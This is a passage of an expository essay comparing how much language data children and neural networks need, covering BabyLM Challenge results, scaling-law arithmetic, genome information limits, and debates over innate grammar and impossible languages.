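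Patel's figure for people is on the high side. In 2017, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues used recordings of American families to estimate that small children hear a few million words a year. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites that work and puts the total by the start of adolescence at under 100 million. Bazin and colleagues give about 50 million by the age of five, a much faster rate. In 2023, the psychologist Michael Frank compared children with language models and found a difference of four or five orders of magnitude in the amount of language data. The estimates for children differ by a factor of two or three, so the choice between them doesn't affect the argument.

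A more basic problem with the ratio is that it compares how much data the two learners consumed, not how much they needed. Total data efficiency compares learners at the same accuracy, but a frontier model and a teenager end up with different abilities. The model can write in dozens of languages and has learned a great deal of law and medicine. According to Wilcox and colleagues, 17% of the training text for Llama 3, a 2024 model, was computer code. A fairer test is to train a network on as many words as a child gets and then measure what it has learned.

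### What 100 million words can teach a network

The BabyLM Challenge has run this test every year since 2023. Its main tracks limit training text to 10 million words (Strict-Small) or 100 million (Strict), and entrants may choose their own text. In 2024, the organisers noticed that networks did better the more times they trained on the text, which favoured teams with more computers and bore little resemblance to how children learn. Since 2025, a network may process at most ten times its word limit, counting repeats.

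Changes to what the network predicts have helped most. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. In 2025, the winner on language tasks with 10 million words practised mostly on hidden words it found hard to guess. With 100 million words, the winner was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text from which many words are missing. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 58.4 for the diffusion model and 63.0 for GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new limits for comparison, so the year brought no progress in that track. Presenting easy text before hard text was again the most popular idea but again not among the most effective.

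On BLiMP, the broad collection of minimal pairs, a better network design and training task more than made up for having a tenth of the text. Bazin and colleagues list a score of 75% for a GPT-2 network trained on 100 million words, and 80% for the 2023 winner's design, which fills in hidden words, trained on only 10 million.

In the 2026 round, the tests also covered knowledge of the world and everyday reasoning. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes an entry that ranked sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word track at the time of writing. Some of this network's attention passes on how two words are related and a marker of the earlier word's position, instead of information about the earlier word itself. The idea comes partly from an experiment in which seven-month-old babies heard invented syllables in a pattern such as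 ABA and recognised the same pattern in new syllables. In the table, GPT-2 is the organisers' baseline.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | Relational network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50 | 74.7 | 79.5 |
| Elementary world knowledge (EWoK) | 50 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Properties of new concepts (COMPS) | 50 | 55.9 | 59.2 |
| Keeping track of what is in which box | 20 | 16.9 | 20.9 |
| Everyday physical actions (GlobalPIQA) | 37.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |

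The networks learned a good deal of grammar and very little else. The score of 59.5 for world knowledge was the highest in the track. In the last two rows, a network that had processed a child's supply of words ten times did no better than chance at identifying what was in a box after someone had moved things around. (One of the team's other networks scored 33.6 on the box test, while two trained the same way from different starting points scored 20.8, so the score depends partly on luck.) If we compared children and networks only on grammar, the difference in data efficiency would look much smaller than 50,000-fold.

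The leading entries with 10 million words show the same pattern. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two of the team's models with the eight best from other teams on the leaderboard as of 8 September 2026. BLiMP scores ranged from 67.1 to 73.1, and scores for everyday physical actions ranged from 36.1 to 40.7, around the 37.5 expected from guessing. The team's newer model had the highest overall score, 42.25, which was 0.45 points above the best outside entry. The overall score is an average that also includes how well a network predicts people's reading times and the order in which children learn words. Qiushi Engine, an AI system that plans and runs its own experiments, did the research.

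Networks of this size also fail at in-context learning, which means learning a new task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to use such prompts in the 2025 tests but gave up because the ability did not emerge reliably from so little text. They cite research from 2022 on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. In-context learning seems to depend on these heads, which formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times Patel's count of the words in a whole childhood. A language model therefore seems to need more unlabelled text than any person ever encounters before it can learn from a few labelled examples in a prompt, at least with current training methods.

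### Help from a model that has already read everything

In 2026, the organisers began letting entrants in the main tracks use a second model as a teacher. The teacher may write training text or give feedback, but its text counts towards the word limit, and it may not reveal its internal numbers or probabilities. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, compare this arrangement to a child's contact with caregivers and peers. They also introduced a track with 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese combined.

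Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Qwenfant* that their entry led the new track when they submitted it, averaging 50.2 on the public tests compared with 38.9 for the organisers' baseline. About nine points of this eleven-point difference came from preparing the text. Joining short pieces, many as short as "Right.", into passages of 512 words added more than six points. Using a pretrained language model to shorten the passages and translate them into the other two languages added another 2.7.

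Joining the passages is a gain in data efficiency. It is less clear whether the last 2.7 points count as one, because the model that did the rewriting had learned from far more text than the contest allows. A child similarly benefits from the education of a parent who speaks clearly, but that parent learned from a human amount of data.

### Counting what people see

Perhaps people only seem to need little data because the count leaves out everything they see, hear and touch. In 2024, Yann LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much visual data as the largest language models received in training text. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second per fibre and 16,000 waking hours to get about 10¹⁵ bytes, and compared this with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text.

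Ten bytes a second per fibre is probably too much, since measurements in guinea pigs suggest about ten *bits*. We can instead start from 10⁷ bits a second, the estimate for the whole visual system given earlier beside Hinton's arithmetic. Twelve years contain about 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds, so a twelve-year-old has received 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. A training text of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child has received 12 times as much. But if redundancy makes the real flow a hundred times smaller, as the earlier calculation assumed, the child has received only an eighth as much. Patel estimates that everything a person senses before adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which is less than a hundredth of a frontier model's text. Nobody knows how much of what we see is redundant for learning, so we can't tell from these totals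 whether children get more data than machines or less.

People born blind are better evidence. Vision accounts for something like 99% of the data that the senses send to the brain, yet they are as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who use only sign language and writing take in far fewer words than Patel's 200 million, and they too reach normal intelligence. Patel concludes that people's intelligence does not come from the billions of sensory tokens they take in.

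This is convincing as a claim about quantity, and it is a problem for Hinton's argument that the brain must need the 100,000 constraints a second that perception supplies. If a brain can lose almost all of them and still develop normally, it can't have needed them all. Experience other than language may still be important. A blind child handles cups and bumps into tables, and can learn from touch most of what a sighted child learns from sight about solid objects and where they go, perhaps from far less data.

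Adding visual input has not yet helped machines much at this scale. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in BabyLM's track for text with pictures beat the organisers' baselines. In the head-camera experiments, adding the infants' video to the recorded speech did not improve a network's language. These results may be due more to poor methods of combining words and pictures than to a lack of information in the pictures.

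### What evolution could have passed on

The human genome holds far less information than the weights of a large network, which makes it hard to count the hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind a newborn brain as its pretraining. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. A network with 5 trillion weights, roughly the size Patel assumes for frontier models, takes up 10 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or about 13,000 times as much.

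The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar calculation for the brain in 2019. Specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons a synapse connects to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses, a complete wiring diagram would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the whole genome described the brain. So we cannot have inherited a trained network as a list of connection strengths.

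Zador drew a different lesson from this than Patel does. Many animals can do complicated things almost from birth, so the genome must contain compact rules that build useful circuits. Zador suggested that having to fit the instructions for a brain into so small a genome may even force evolution to find general solutions. Patel accepts that evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning, and insists only that the equivalent of training the weights happens within a lifetime.

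The genome argument therefore rules out stored knowledge on the scale of a language model, but not a one-bit preference for hierarchical grammars, which could still let a child learn from much less data.

### What a bigger network would save

The brain has perhaps twenty times as many synapses as a frontier model has weights, and larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured this in 2022 by training more than 400 networks, and used the results to build a model called Chinchilla. Their formula for the loss is

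L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the cost of having too few weights and the third is the cost of having too little data. With the formula, we can work out how much data an infinitely large network would save:

1. Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split of a fixed budget, raising N by 1% and lowering D by 1% leaves the loss unchanged.
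2. This change lowers the second term by α percent of its value and raises the third by β percent, so α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ.
3. The second term is therefore β/α times the third, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/Dᵝ.
4. With unlimited weights the second term disappears. To reach the same loss, the infinite network needs an amount of data D′ for which B/D′ᵝ = (1 + β/α) × B/Dᵝ.
5. The saving is D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

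The result does not depend on A, B, E or the size of the original network. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. The constants that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024 give about 7. So if a network makes the best use of its budget with 15 trillion tokens, an infinitely large network would still need around 2 trillion to do as well, or 10,000 times what a person gets. Patel reaches the same conclusion using a round factor of ten.

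The factor of eight applies only to networks that split their budget in this way. Companies often train a small model on far more text than this split calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a second term of 0.175 and a third of 0.084, so an infinite network could reach the same loss with about 1/55 of the data. That is still more than a thousand times as much data as a person needs.

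Another objection is that the formula predicts loss on text, which is a poor measure for comparing people with networks. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people guess the next word of a web text less accurately than even small language models of the time. A person and a network with equal loss have such different abilities that we can't say how many tokens the network would need to match the person in both. Patel infers that people are on a different scaling curve, but they may not be on this kind of curve at all, since most of what people learn from language doesn't make them better at guessing the next word.

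### Choosing what to learn

A language model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next, while a child looks at what is interesting, asks for names, and hears answers that fit the question. Caroline Rowland and colleagues argued in 2025 that children build language actively, using all their senses and social and motor skills that grow as they learn, and that this helps explain why they are so far ahead of machines.

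In theory, a learner that chooses which examples to have labeled can need far fewer labels. In the earlier example of finding the height at which animals count as old, a learner given random examples needed up to 461 labels for an error of 1%. A learner that knows the distribution of heights and picks its own examples needs only seven, because it can ask about an animal in the middle of the uncertain range and so halve the range with each answer. But the benefit depends heavily on the problem. With the ten clusters of animals, choosing reduced the number of labels only from 29 to 10.

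BabyLM's 2025 round included a first test of interaction. In the winning entry, a network continued a story, a larger model graded the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity, and the network learned from the grades as rewards. It scored 54.4 on the language tasks, just above the baseline for that track (54.1) and below the diffusion model that had learned from text alone (58.4). The result counts against the idea that feedback is all that networks lack. But the network could not ask questions or choose what to hear about, and nobody pointed at objects for it, so the experiment left out most of what Rowland and colleagues have in mind.

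### Getting more from the same data

AI companies have had little reason to use less text, since for years it was cheaper to collect more. One easy way to use less is to repeat it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on an equivalent amount of new text.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses relations between documents that ordinary training ignores. Two articles about the same safari share a subject, but a network that reads them separately gets no direct practice in connecting them. The method works like this:

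1. Find pairs of similar documents in the training text.
2. Train a model to write one document of each pair when given the other.
3. Use it to write new documents based on the rest of the text.
4. Pretrain on the old and new documents together.

With networks of 3 and 6 billion weights and up to a trillion training tokens, adding the new documents helped more than repeating the old ones. The new documents produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as many different documents. The model that wrote them was trained on the same text as the final model, unlike the one that did the rewriting in *Qwenfant*, although a separate pretrained model found the pairs of similar documents.

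Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on data that has no meaning. They used cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change at every step according to a rule about their neighbours. The researchers generated many sequences of grids, each with a different random rule, and left out those that were too regular or too chaotic. To predict the next steps, a network has to infer the rule from the earlier ones. After training on 160 million tokens of these sequences, networks learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, so they needed about a third less text. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead helped less.

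Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention weights, so the networks had apparently learned to infer rules from what came before. BabyLM networks fail to develop this sort of ability from 100 million words. The result also illustrates the argument about evolution. A few lines of code can generate all the practice data, so a bias that would take billions of words to learn might need very little room in a genome.

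The largest reductions in data have come in games, where a learner can practise inside a learned model of the game. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns how a game responds to its moves and uses that model to plan. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human reference score in 15 of 26 Atari games, but it did very badly in some that require long exploration. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in Minecraft using only about 2,500 hours of recorded play. It learned most of what it needed to know about the effects of actions even when just 100 of those hours came with a record of the keys and mouse movements. These records serve as labels, so the result extends the pretraining argument to a setting with plentiful video and few labels.

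None of these gains is close to a factor of 10,000. They may not multiply when combined, since a larger network and a better training task could remove the same inefficiency. Most of them also use more computation per real example.

### Where the disagreement lies

Patel thinks that the gap is real and that making current models larger cannot close it. Others reply that most of it comes from unfair comparisons. In their example, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already had 16 years of practice with moving objects, while a self-driving car's network starts from nothing. They expect known techniques such as learned models of the world, imagined practice and synthetic data to close most of the remaining gap, but to require a lot of computing.

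Both sides accept that a teenager learning to drive has a head start from 16 years of experience. Patel says that even counting those years, self-driving systems have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, and that pretrained language models still need a lot of teaching for each further skill. The other side attributes part of the difference in driving to hardware, because a smaller network needs more data. The computer in a recent Tesla has room for about 32 billion weights, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses.

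The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a person's driving lessons with all the data behind a self-driving car. But suppose we gave an existing general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving lessons. Byrnes is confident that it would not learn to drive as well as a person, because otherwise companies would have taken this much easier route. A defender of current methods gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, with some standard additions and about two years of varied driving experience, could do it.

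The two sides therefore disagree about the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Byrnes's argument from the companies' behaviour is weaker than it sounds, because such a network might be too expensive to train and too large to run in a car. But the burden of proof is on those who think the known parts are sufficient, and driving in a city is very different from playing an Atari game.

They also disagree about whether imagined practice counts as data. Byrnes thinks it should count when we compare machines with brains, because a person replaying yesterday's mistakes is not taking in anything new at the same time. BabyLM's limit on repeated text follows similar reasoning. But a company that is short of recordings wants practice that requires no new ones.

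### The faster fall in loss

Recent models may already be learning more from each word. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on how well its successive base models predict the company's own code. Using these results, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

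More data alone is an unlikely explanation. With β = 0.28, each halving of the third term of the Chinchilla formula takes about 12 times as much text, so progress by scaling should slow down. Something else must have improved. Candidates include better use of data, a much larger computing budget, methods that save computing but not text, and training data that happens to resemble OpenAI's code more closely than before.

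The dates and losses aren't enough to distinguish between these. Researchers would have to train a 2025 method and a 2026 method on the same text, with the same limit on repeats, and compare the results. If the newer method reached the older method's loss with a tenth of the text, the gain in total data efficiency would be larger than the Chinchilla formula permits even with an infinitely large network. By Patel's count, a frontier model would still need thousands of times as much data as a person.

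## What a network's success or failure says about innate knowledge

People on both sides of the dispute about innate grammar cite language models as evidence. These models learn from so much more text than children do that they may seem irrelevant to what children are born with. Whether people are right to cite them depends partly on what "innate" can mean for a network.

A child's innate knowledge is whatever does not come from the child's own experience. The nearest equivalent in a network is whatever is in place before training, but training can have more than one stage. mT5 was already biased toward hierarchical rules when Mueller and colleagues began to train it on ambiguous questions, but that bias came from pretraining on other text. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concerns what a child has before hearing any speech, so the right comparison is with a network that has not yet been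 trained on any text.

### Three claims called nativism

The philosophers Ramsey and Stich (1990), in *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, asked what would follow if networks one day learned language as well as children do. They concluded that the threat to nativism would be small, partly because nativism can mean any of these claims:

- Minimal nativism: children have a strong innate bias towards some grammars and against others.
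- Anti-empiricism: this bias goes beyond the general good sense, such as a preference for simple theories, that a scientist would use.
- Rationalism: the bias is specific to language and useless for anything else.

No network could refute minimal nativism, the claim that children learn language with a strongly biased learning mechanism. Infinitely many possible trained networks would give the same results for the sentences a child hears but different results for other sentences. If training reliably produces one that also matches adult speakers' judgments of those other sentences, the training must be strongly biased.

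The case for anti-empiricism rests on a thought experiment of Chomsky's. A competent scientist studies everything a child hears but is not allowed to learn the language herself. Take the sentence *She told me three funny stories, but I didn't like the one about Max*. One grammar lets *the one* mean only "the story", and another, correctly, also lets it mean "the funny story". If the two grammars are equally simple and the child's data almost never distinguish them, the scientist cannot choose between them. A child who chooses correctly must be using something the scientist lacks. A network that also chose correctly would not refute this, because it might also rely on a bias that a competent scientist would not have.

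Rationalism is the only one of the three that a network could directly refute. Ramsey and Stich write that a network would challenge it if it matched much of what children achieve without any parts specialised for language, and much the same network could also master very different tasks. Whether today's networks meet the first condition depends on where their biases come from.

### Four places where a bias can hide

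Most language models use the transformer architecture, which engineers developed for translation. It also works on photographs and on video of a chick's box, so it is not specific to language. A stack memory biases a network towards nested phrases, but this bias is not specific to language either, because computer code and arithmetic also have nested parts. By contrast, networks that receive the correct phrase structure of every sentence get help that is useful only for language.

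A nativist could object that engineers choose designs that work well on text, much as evolution might have selected brains that work well on speech. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) ask what these built-in biases are, if not a form of Universal Grammar, Chomsky's term for our innate knowledge of language. But if any helpful bias counts as Universal Grammar, the claim that humans have it amounts only to minimal nativism, which hardly anyone denies.

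A network's initial weights are usually random and contain no information about language, but McCoy and Griffiths distilled a Bayesian prior into them. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another set of initial weights, which made natural language easier to learn relative to artificially distorted versions. Such weights amount to a bias towards language. Weights trained on cellular automata also speed up the learning of text, but nobody would call them linguistic knowledge.

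The training objective can determine which rule a network learns, even when it is as general as predicting the next item in a sequence. In a 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues, recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a word-order rule. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data but trained their networks to predict the next item, a more realistic objective, and those networks learned the hierarchical rule. A child's preference for hierarchical rules might similarly come from predicting or understanding speech, rather than from a stored preference.

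The **tokeniser**, which cuts text into words and pieces of words, is the one part that is plainly specific to language. It also brings in outside data. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) limited its networks to about 10 million words but used tokenisers built from much larger collections. But a tokeniser supplies only units, without rules for combining them, so it gives little direct help with forming questions.

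An ordinary language model therefore has some help that is specific to language, but nothing resembling the innate principles that linguists have proposed.

### Why success is more informative than failure

In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) explain how to draw conclusions about children from such networks. Researchers choose a rule that people know and an ingredient that might be necessary for learning it, such as direct examples or an innate preference. They then train a network without that ingredient and test whether it still learns the rule.

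If a network without some ingredient, such as innate knowledge of grammar, learns a rule and has no advantage over a child, then a child could learn the rule without that ingredient too. If the network fails, the missing ingredient may be the reason, but so may anything else that children have and the network lacks. A failure would be evidence that children need the ingredient only if the network had all of a child's other advantages, including sight, touch, tone of voice and conversation. Reducing a network's training text is much easier than giving it all of a child's experience, so in practice successes are more informative.

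The networks that learned *a beautiful five days* from text without any such phrases show that a learner can acquire the construction without examples or innate knowledge of it. That children can do the same is only probable, because networks have advantages that children lack. Warstadt and Bowman list punctuation, edited writing and a larger working memory.

The networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained on speech to children are one example of failure, because they mostly followed the word-order rule. They had no access to what the speakers meant, so their failure is weak evidence about whether children need an innate bias.

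The reasoning assumes that an extra advantage never hinders learning. Warstadt and Bowman state this assumption for one advantage, the connection between words and the world, but it is not always safe. Mueller and Linzen's network formed fewer correct questions after 100 million words of Wikipedia than after 10 million, and Newport proposed that children benefit from their poor memory. So if a network learns a rule from text alone, we can't be quite certain that a child could learn it amid everyday distractions.

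Even if a network learned a rule perfectly, that would not show how children acquire it. Knowing a rule at birth is quicker than learning it, so evolution may have built in rules that children could have learned.

### Piantadosi's case against Chomsky

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi makes the boldest use of such evidence, in an argument that began to circulate in 2023. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) points out that nobody had to build any of the proposed innate principles into these models. They learned to form questions, use pronouns and embed clauses by predicting text. He contrasts this with a syntax textbook's "proof" that parts of syntax must be innate because no one could learn an infinite system.

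He is right that Gold's theorem never supported such a sweeping claim, and a working language model is a clear counterexample. But a model trained on thousands of times as many words as a child receives has an advantage over the child, so its success does not show that a child could learn language without innate grammar. Kodner and colleagues make this their first objection, calling rapid learning from little exposure the central mystery of language learning.

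Piantadosi answers that most of the extra text probably teaches models about the world. He cites a 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that networks encode most syntactic and semantic features after 10 to 100 million words, and he predicts that small design changes will let models learn from as much data as a child gets. The results from BabyLM and PoSH-Bench only partly support him. Networks learn grammar much earlier than knowledge of the world, but they still do badly on some of the constructions that matter most to the argument.

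Other critics object that language models are poor theories of human cognition, whatever they can learn. One version of this objection is that a model of a person should make the same distinctions as a person after the same amount of data. The networks that failed on parasitic gaps don't meet this standard, which is a good reason not to treat them as models of children. Their failure is weaker evidence that children have innate grammar, because the networks also lacked many other things that children have.

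Another version concerns what languages have in common. Roni Katzir, one of the linguists behind the parasitic-gap study, points to words like *every* and *most*. To check whether every zebra is striped, we need to look only at the zebras. No known language seems to have a word of this kind that would also require us to count the striped things that aren't zebras. Katzir argues that patterns like this reflect innate biases that language models lack. Piantadosi replies that more general principles could produce this pattern, and that nobody has carefully compared any such universal with other kinds of thinking and shown it to be specific to language. So the existence of a universal isn't enough to prove rationalism, though this reply doesn't establish that the bias is general.

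Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, reject both the view that language models are irrelevant and the view that they make linguistic theory obsolete. In a reply to 25 commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they criticise the inference that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings. People learn language from sound waves but represent more than sounds. Futrell and Mahowald also think that linguistic theory remains the best description of what speakers know, and that researchers should use it to find out what networks have learned.

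This position is consistent. A network's success can show that general learning is able to produce hierarchical structure, even if it does not explain which structures English speakers have or settle how much of that learning takes place in a child. Some commentators, including Rawski and Heinz, who compared the position to a wolf in sheep's clothing, doubted that it was really a middle position.

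### Languages that no child could learn

Piantadosi's critics also worry that networks learn *too* easily. Chomsky compared language models to a physicist whose theory is "Anything goes", which fits every possible observation and so explains none. If a network learns a language with absurd rules as easily as English, its success can't explain why human languages lack them. In a 2023 newspaper article, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed that such systems are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

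Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by distorting a collection of English text from the BabyLM Challenge. Their languages included the following, shown here with the sentence *The zebra eats dry grass near the river*:

- Random shuffle: every sentence gets its own random order.
- Fixed shuffle: the order is scrambled, but all sentences with the same number of tokens get the same scrambling.
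- Even-odd: every other word comes first, then the rest, giving *The eats grass the zebra dry near river*.
- Full reversal: *river the near grass dry eats zebra The*.
- Late ending: the verb's ending comes four words after the verb, giving *The zebra eat dry grass near the -s river*.

They trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on each language, five times with different starting weights, and tested them on 10,000 sentences. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

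Undistorted English always gave lower perplexity than the shuffled versions, and the differences were clear after about 500 training steps. Random shuffling raised perplexity the most, followed by fixed shuffling. Shuffling within small groups of tokens raised it less, and groups of three raised it less than groups of ten. Reversal made little difference.

The late ending also made little difference to overall perplexity, so the researchers measured how well the networks predicted the ending itself. The networks predicted it best when it came directly after the verb. They did better at counting four tokens than four words, presumably because tokens are the units they process.

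Kallini and colleagues then looked inside these networks by replacing the internal numbers for a singular subject with those for a plural one and checking whether the network now predicted a plural ending. All three kinds of network passed this information from the subject to the position just before the ending in much the same way. The network with normal endings did so almost perfectly after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others.

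Some networks learn some languages more easily than others. Kallini and colleagues suggest that the cause is a bias towards information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together. This fits the results well, since reversing the word order keeps neighbouring words together and shuffling it separates them. But this is not a bias towards phrase structure, and it isn't specific to language.

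### How far the preference goes

Random shuffling is a poor test of bias because it destroys information. Eight different words have 40,320 possible orders, so even a perfect learner would have to guess. A fixed shuffle is a better test because anyone who knew the scrambling could undo it, so an ideal learner would eventually find the sentences as predictable as English. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the hard languages are just more complex or random. A fixed shuffle does add some complexity, since it needs a separate scrambling for each sentence length. They think the networks' success with several of the simpler impossible languages is enough to rule out the networks as models of human learning.

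The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiments don't compare impossible languages with languages based on phrases. In the late-ending test, for instance, the normal version puts the ending zero words after the verb and the strange version puts it four words after. Both rules can be stated by word position, so the test shows a preference for short distances rather than hierarchical rules.

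In *Anything Goes?*, Yang and colleagues repeated the shuffling experiments with 12 languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences. Within each language, the real version was easier for the network than its distorted versions, except that Italian with neighbouring tokens swapped was about as easy as real Italian. This pattern did not hold across languages, since English shuffled in groups of three was easier than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), networks often learned the impossible version of a language more easily than the real one.

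Yang and colleagues also made a subtler change, rearranging noun phrases into orders that no known language uses, like *books three the interesting*. These orders were no harder for the networks than real ones. One reason may be that the new order had no exceptions, whereas real English has phrases like *a beautiful five days*. On a separate test of generalisation, networks trained on the real languages did better than those trained on the unattested orders. Children, too, might show an advantage for real languages on some tests but not others.

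The preference seems to be weaker in larger networks. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared networks of different sizes on similar languages. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on these languages than on the matching undistorted text.

| Language | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
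| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Even-odd | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Full reversal | 1% | −0.5% | not given |
| Ending four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages, as Chomsky claimed. The results for the late ending support this, since the penalty almost disappears. The results for the fixed shuffle are less clear. The larger models predict all text better, so a smaller gap in perplexity can still be a large share of their loss. When the figures are converted to losses, the penalty is 15% for GPT-2, 21% for Llama and 17% for Qwen, so it is no smaller for the larger models.

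The comparison also has a problem, because the large models had already learned ordinary language before the researchers fine-tuned them on the distorted versions. An English speaker can learn to read reversed English too, but that is weak evidence about what a baby could learn as a first language. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train the large networks from scratch on each language.

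Nobody has done the corresponding experiment with children. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) notes that the human evidence is much narrower, consisting mainly of the finding that the brain's language networks become progressively less active when people process impossible structures. The same paper calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of impossible languages arbitrary. We therefore know that some strange languages are harder than English for some networks to learn, but not whether the order of difficulty would be similar for children.

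If networks could learn every language equally well, they would be worse models of people, but their success could still prove that a rule is learnable. Suppose a network could learn a counting rule as easily as a hierarchical one. If it learns the hierarchical rule from a child's data, those data must contain enough evidence for that rule. A less biased network makes the proof stronger. We would still need to explain why no human language has rules based on counting words. The reason might be an innate bias, the limits of memory or the needs of communication.

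### Early knowledge and abundant data

The same questions arise outside language. In 2017, Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that children learn new things quickly because they already understand some basic facts about objects and people, which the paper called "start-up software". Infants expect objects to persist and not to pass through one another, and expect people to have goals. One of the paper's examples was a network that learned each Atari game from about 924 hours of play, while the human player it was compared with had practised for about two.

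They insisted only that this knowledge is in place early, not that it is innate. Whether it is innate hardly matters for label efficiency, because a child who understands objects needs fewer labelled examples either way. But it matters a great deal for total data efficiency, because the child needs data to learn this knowledge and none if it is innate. Aw and colleagues trained a network on 132 hours of one child's video, and their results suggest that a learner can pick up some of this knowledge, such as where objects begin and end, from surprisingly little data, at least with a carefully chosen training task.

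Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argued instead, in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), that brains, like large networks, have so many adjustable connections and so much data that they don't need to discover simple rules. They can fit the data directly and handle new cases by interpolating between familiar ones.

With dense data, almost any sensible bias gives good answers inside the range of the data, but whether the answers are right outside that range depends on the bias. Suppose a learner is given the values of x² at every tenth between 0 and 10 and joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Its error between the points is never more than 0.0025, even though it doesn't use the squaring rule. If it extends the last line to 20, it predicts 299 instead of 400.

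Direct fit is therefore a plausible account of recognising a familiar animal from a new angle, since a child gets millions of overlapping views. It is less plausible for parasitic gaps, which children seldom hear. English questions are somewhere in between. A child may hear only a few hundred that decide between the two rules, but also hears hundreds of thousands of simpler questions and many relative clauses. Whether *Is the zebra that is limping hungry?* lies between familiar sentences or far outside them depends on how the learner represents them. If it represents *the zebra that is limping* as the same kind of unit as *the zebra*, the new question is very close to *Is the zebra hungry?*
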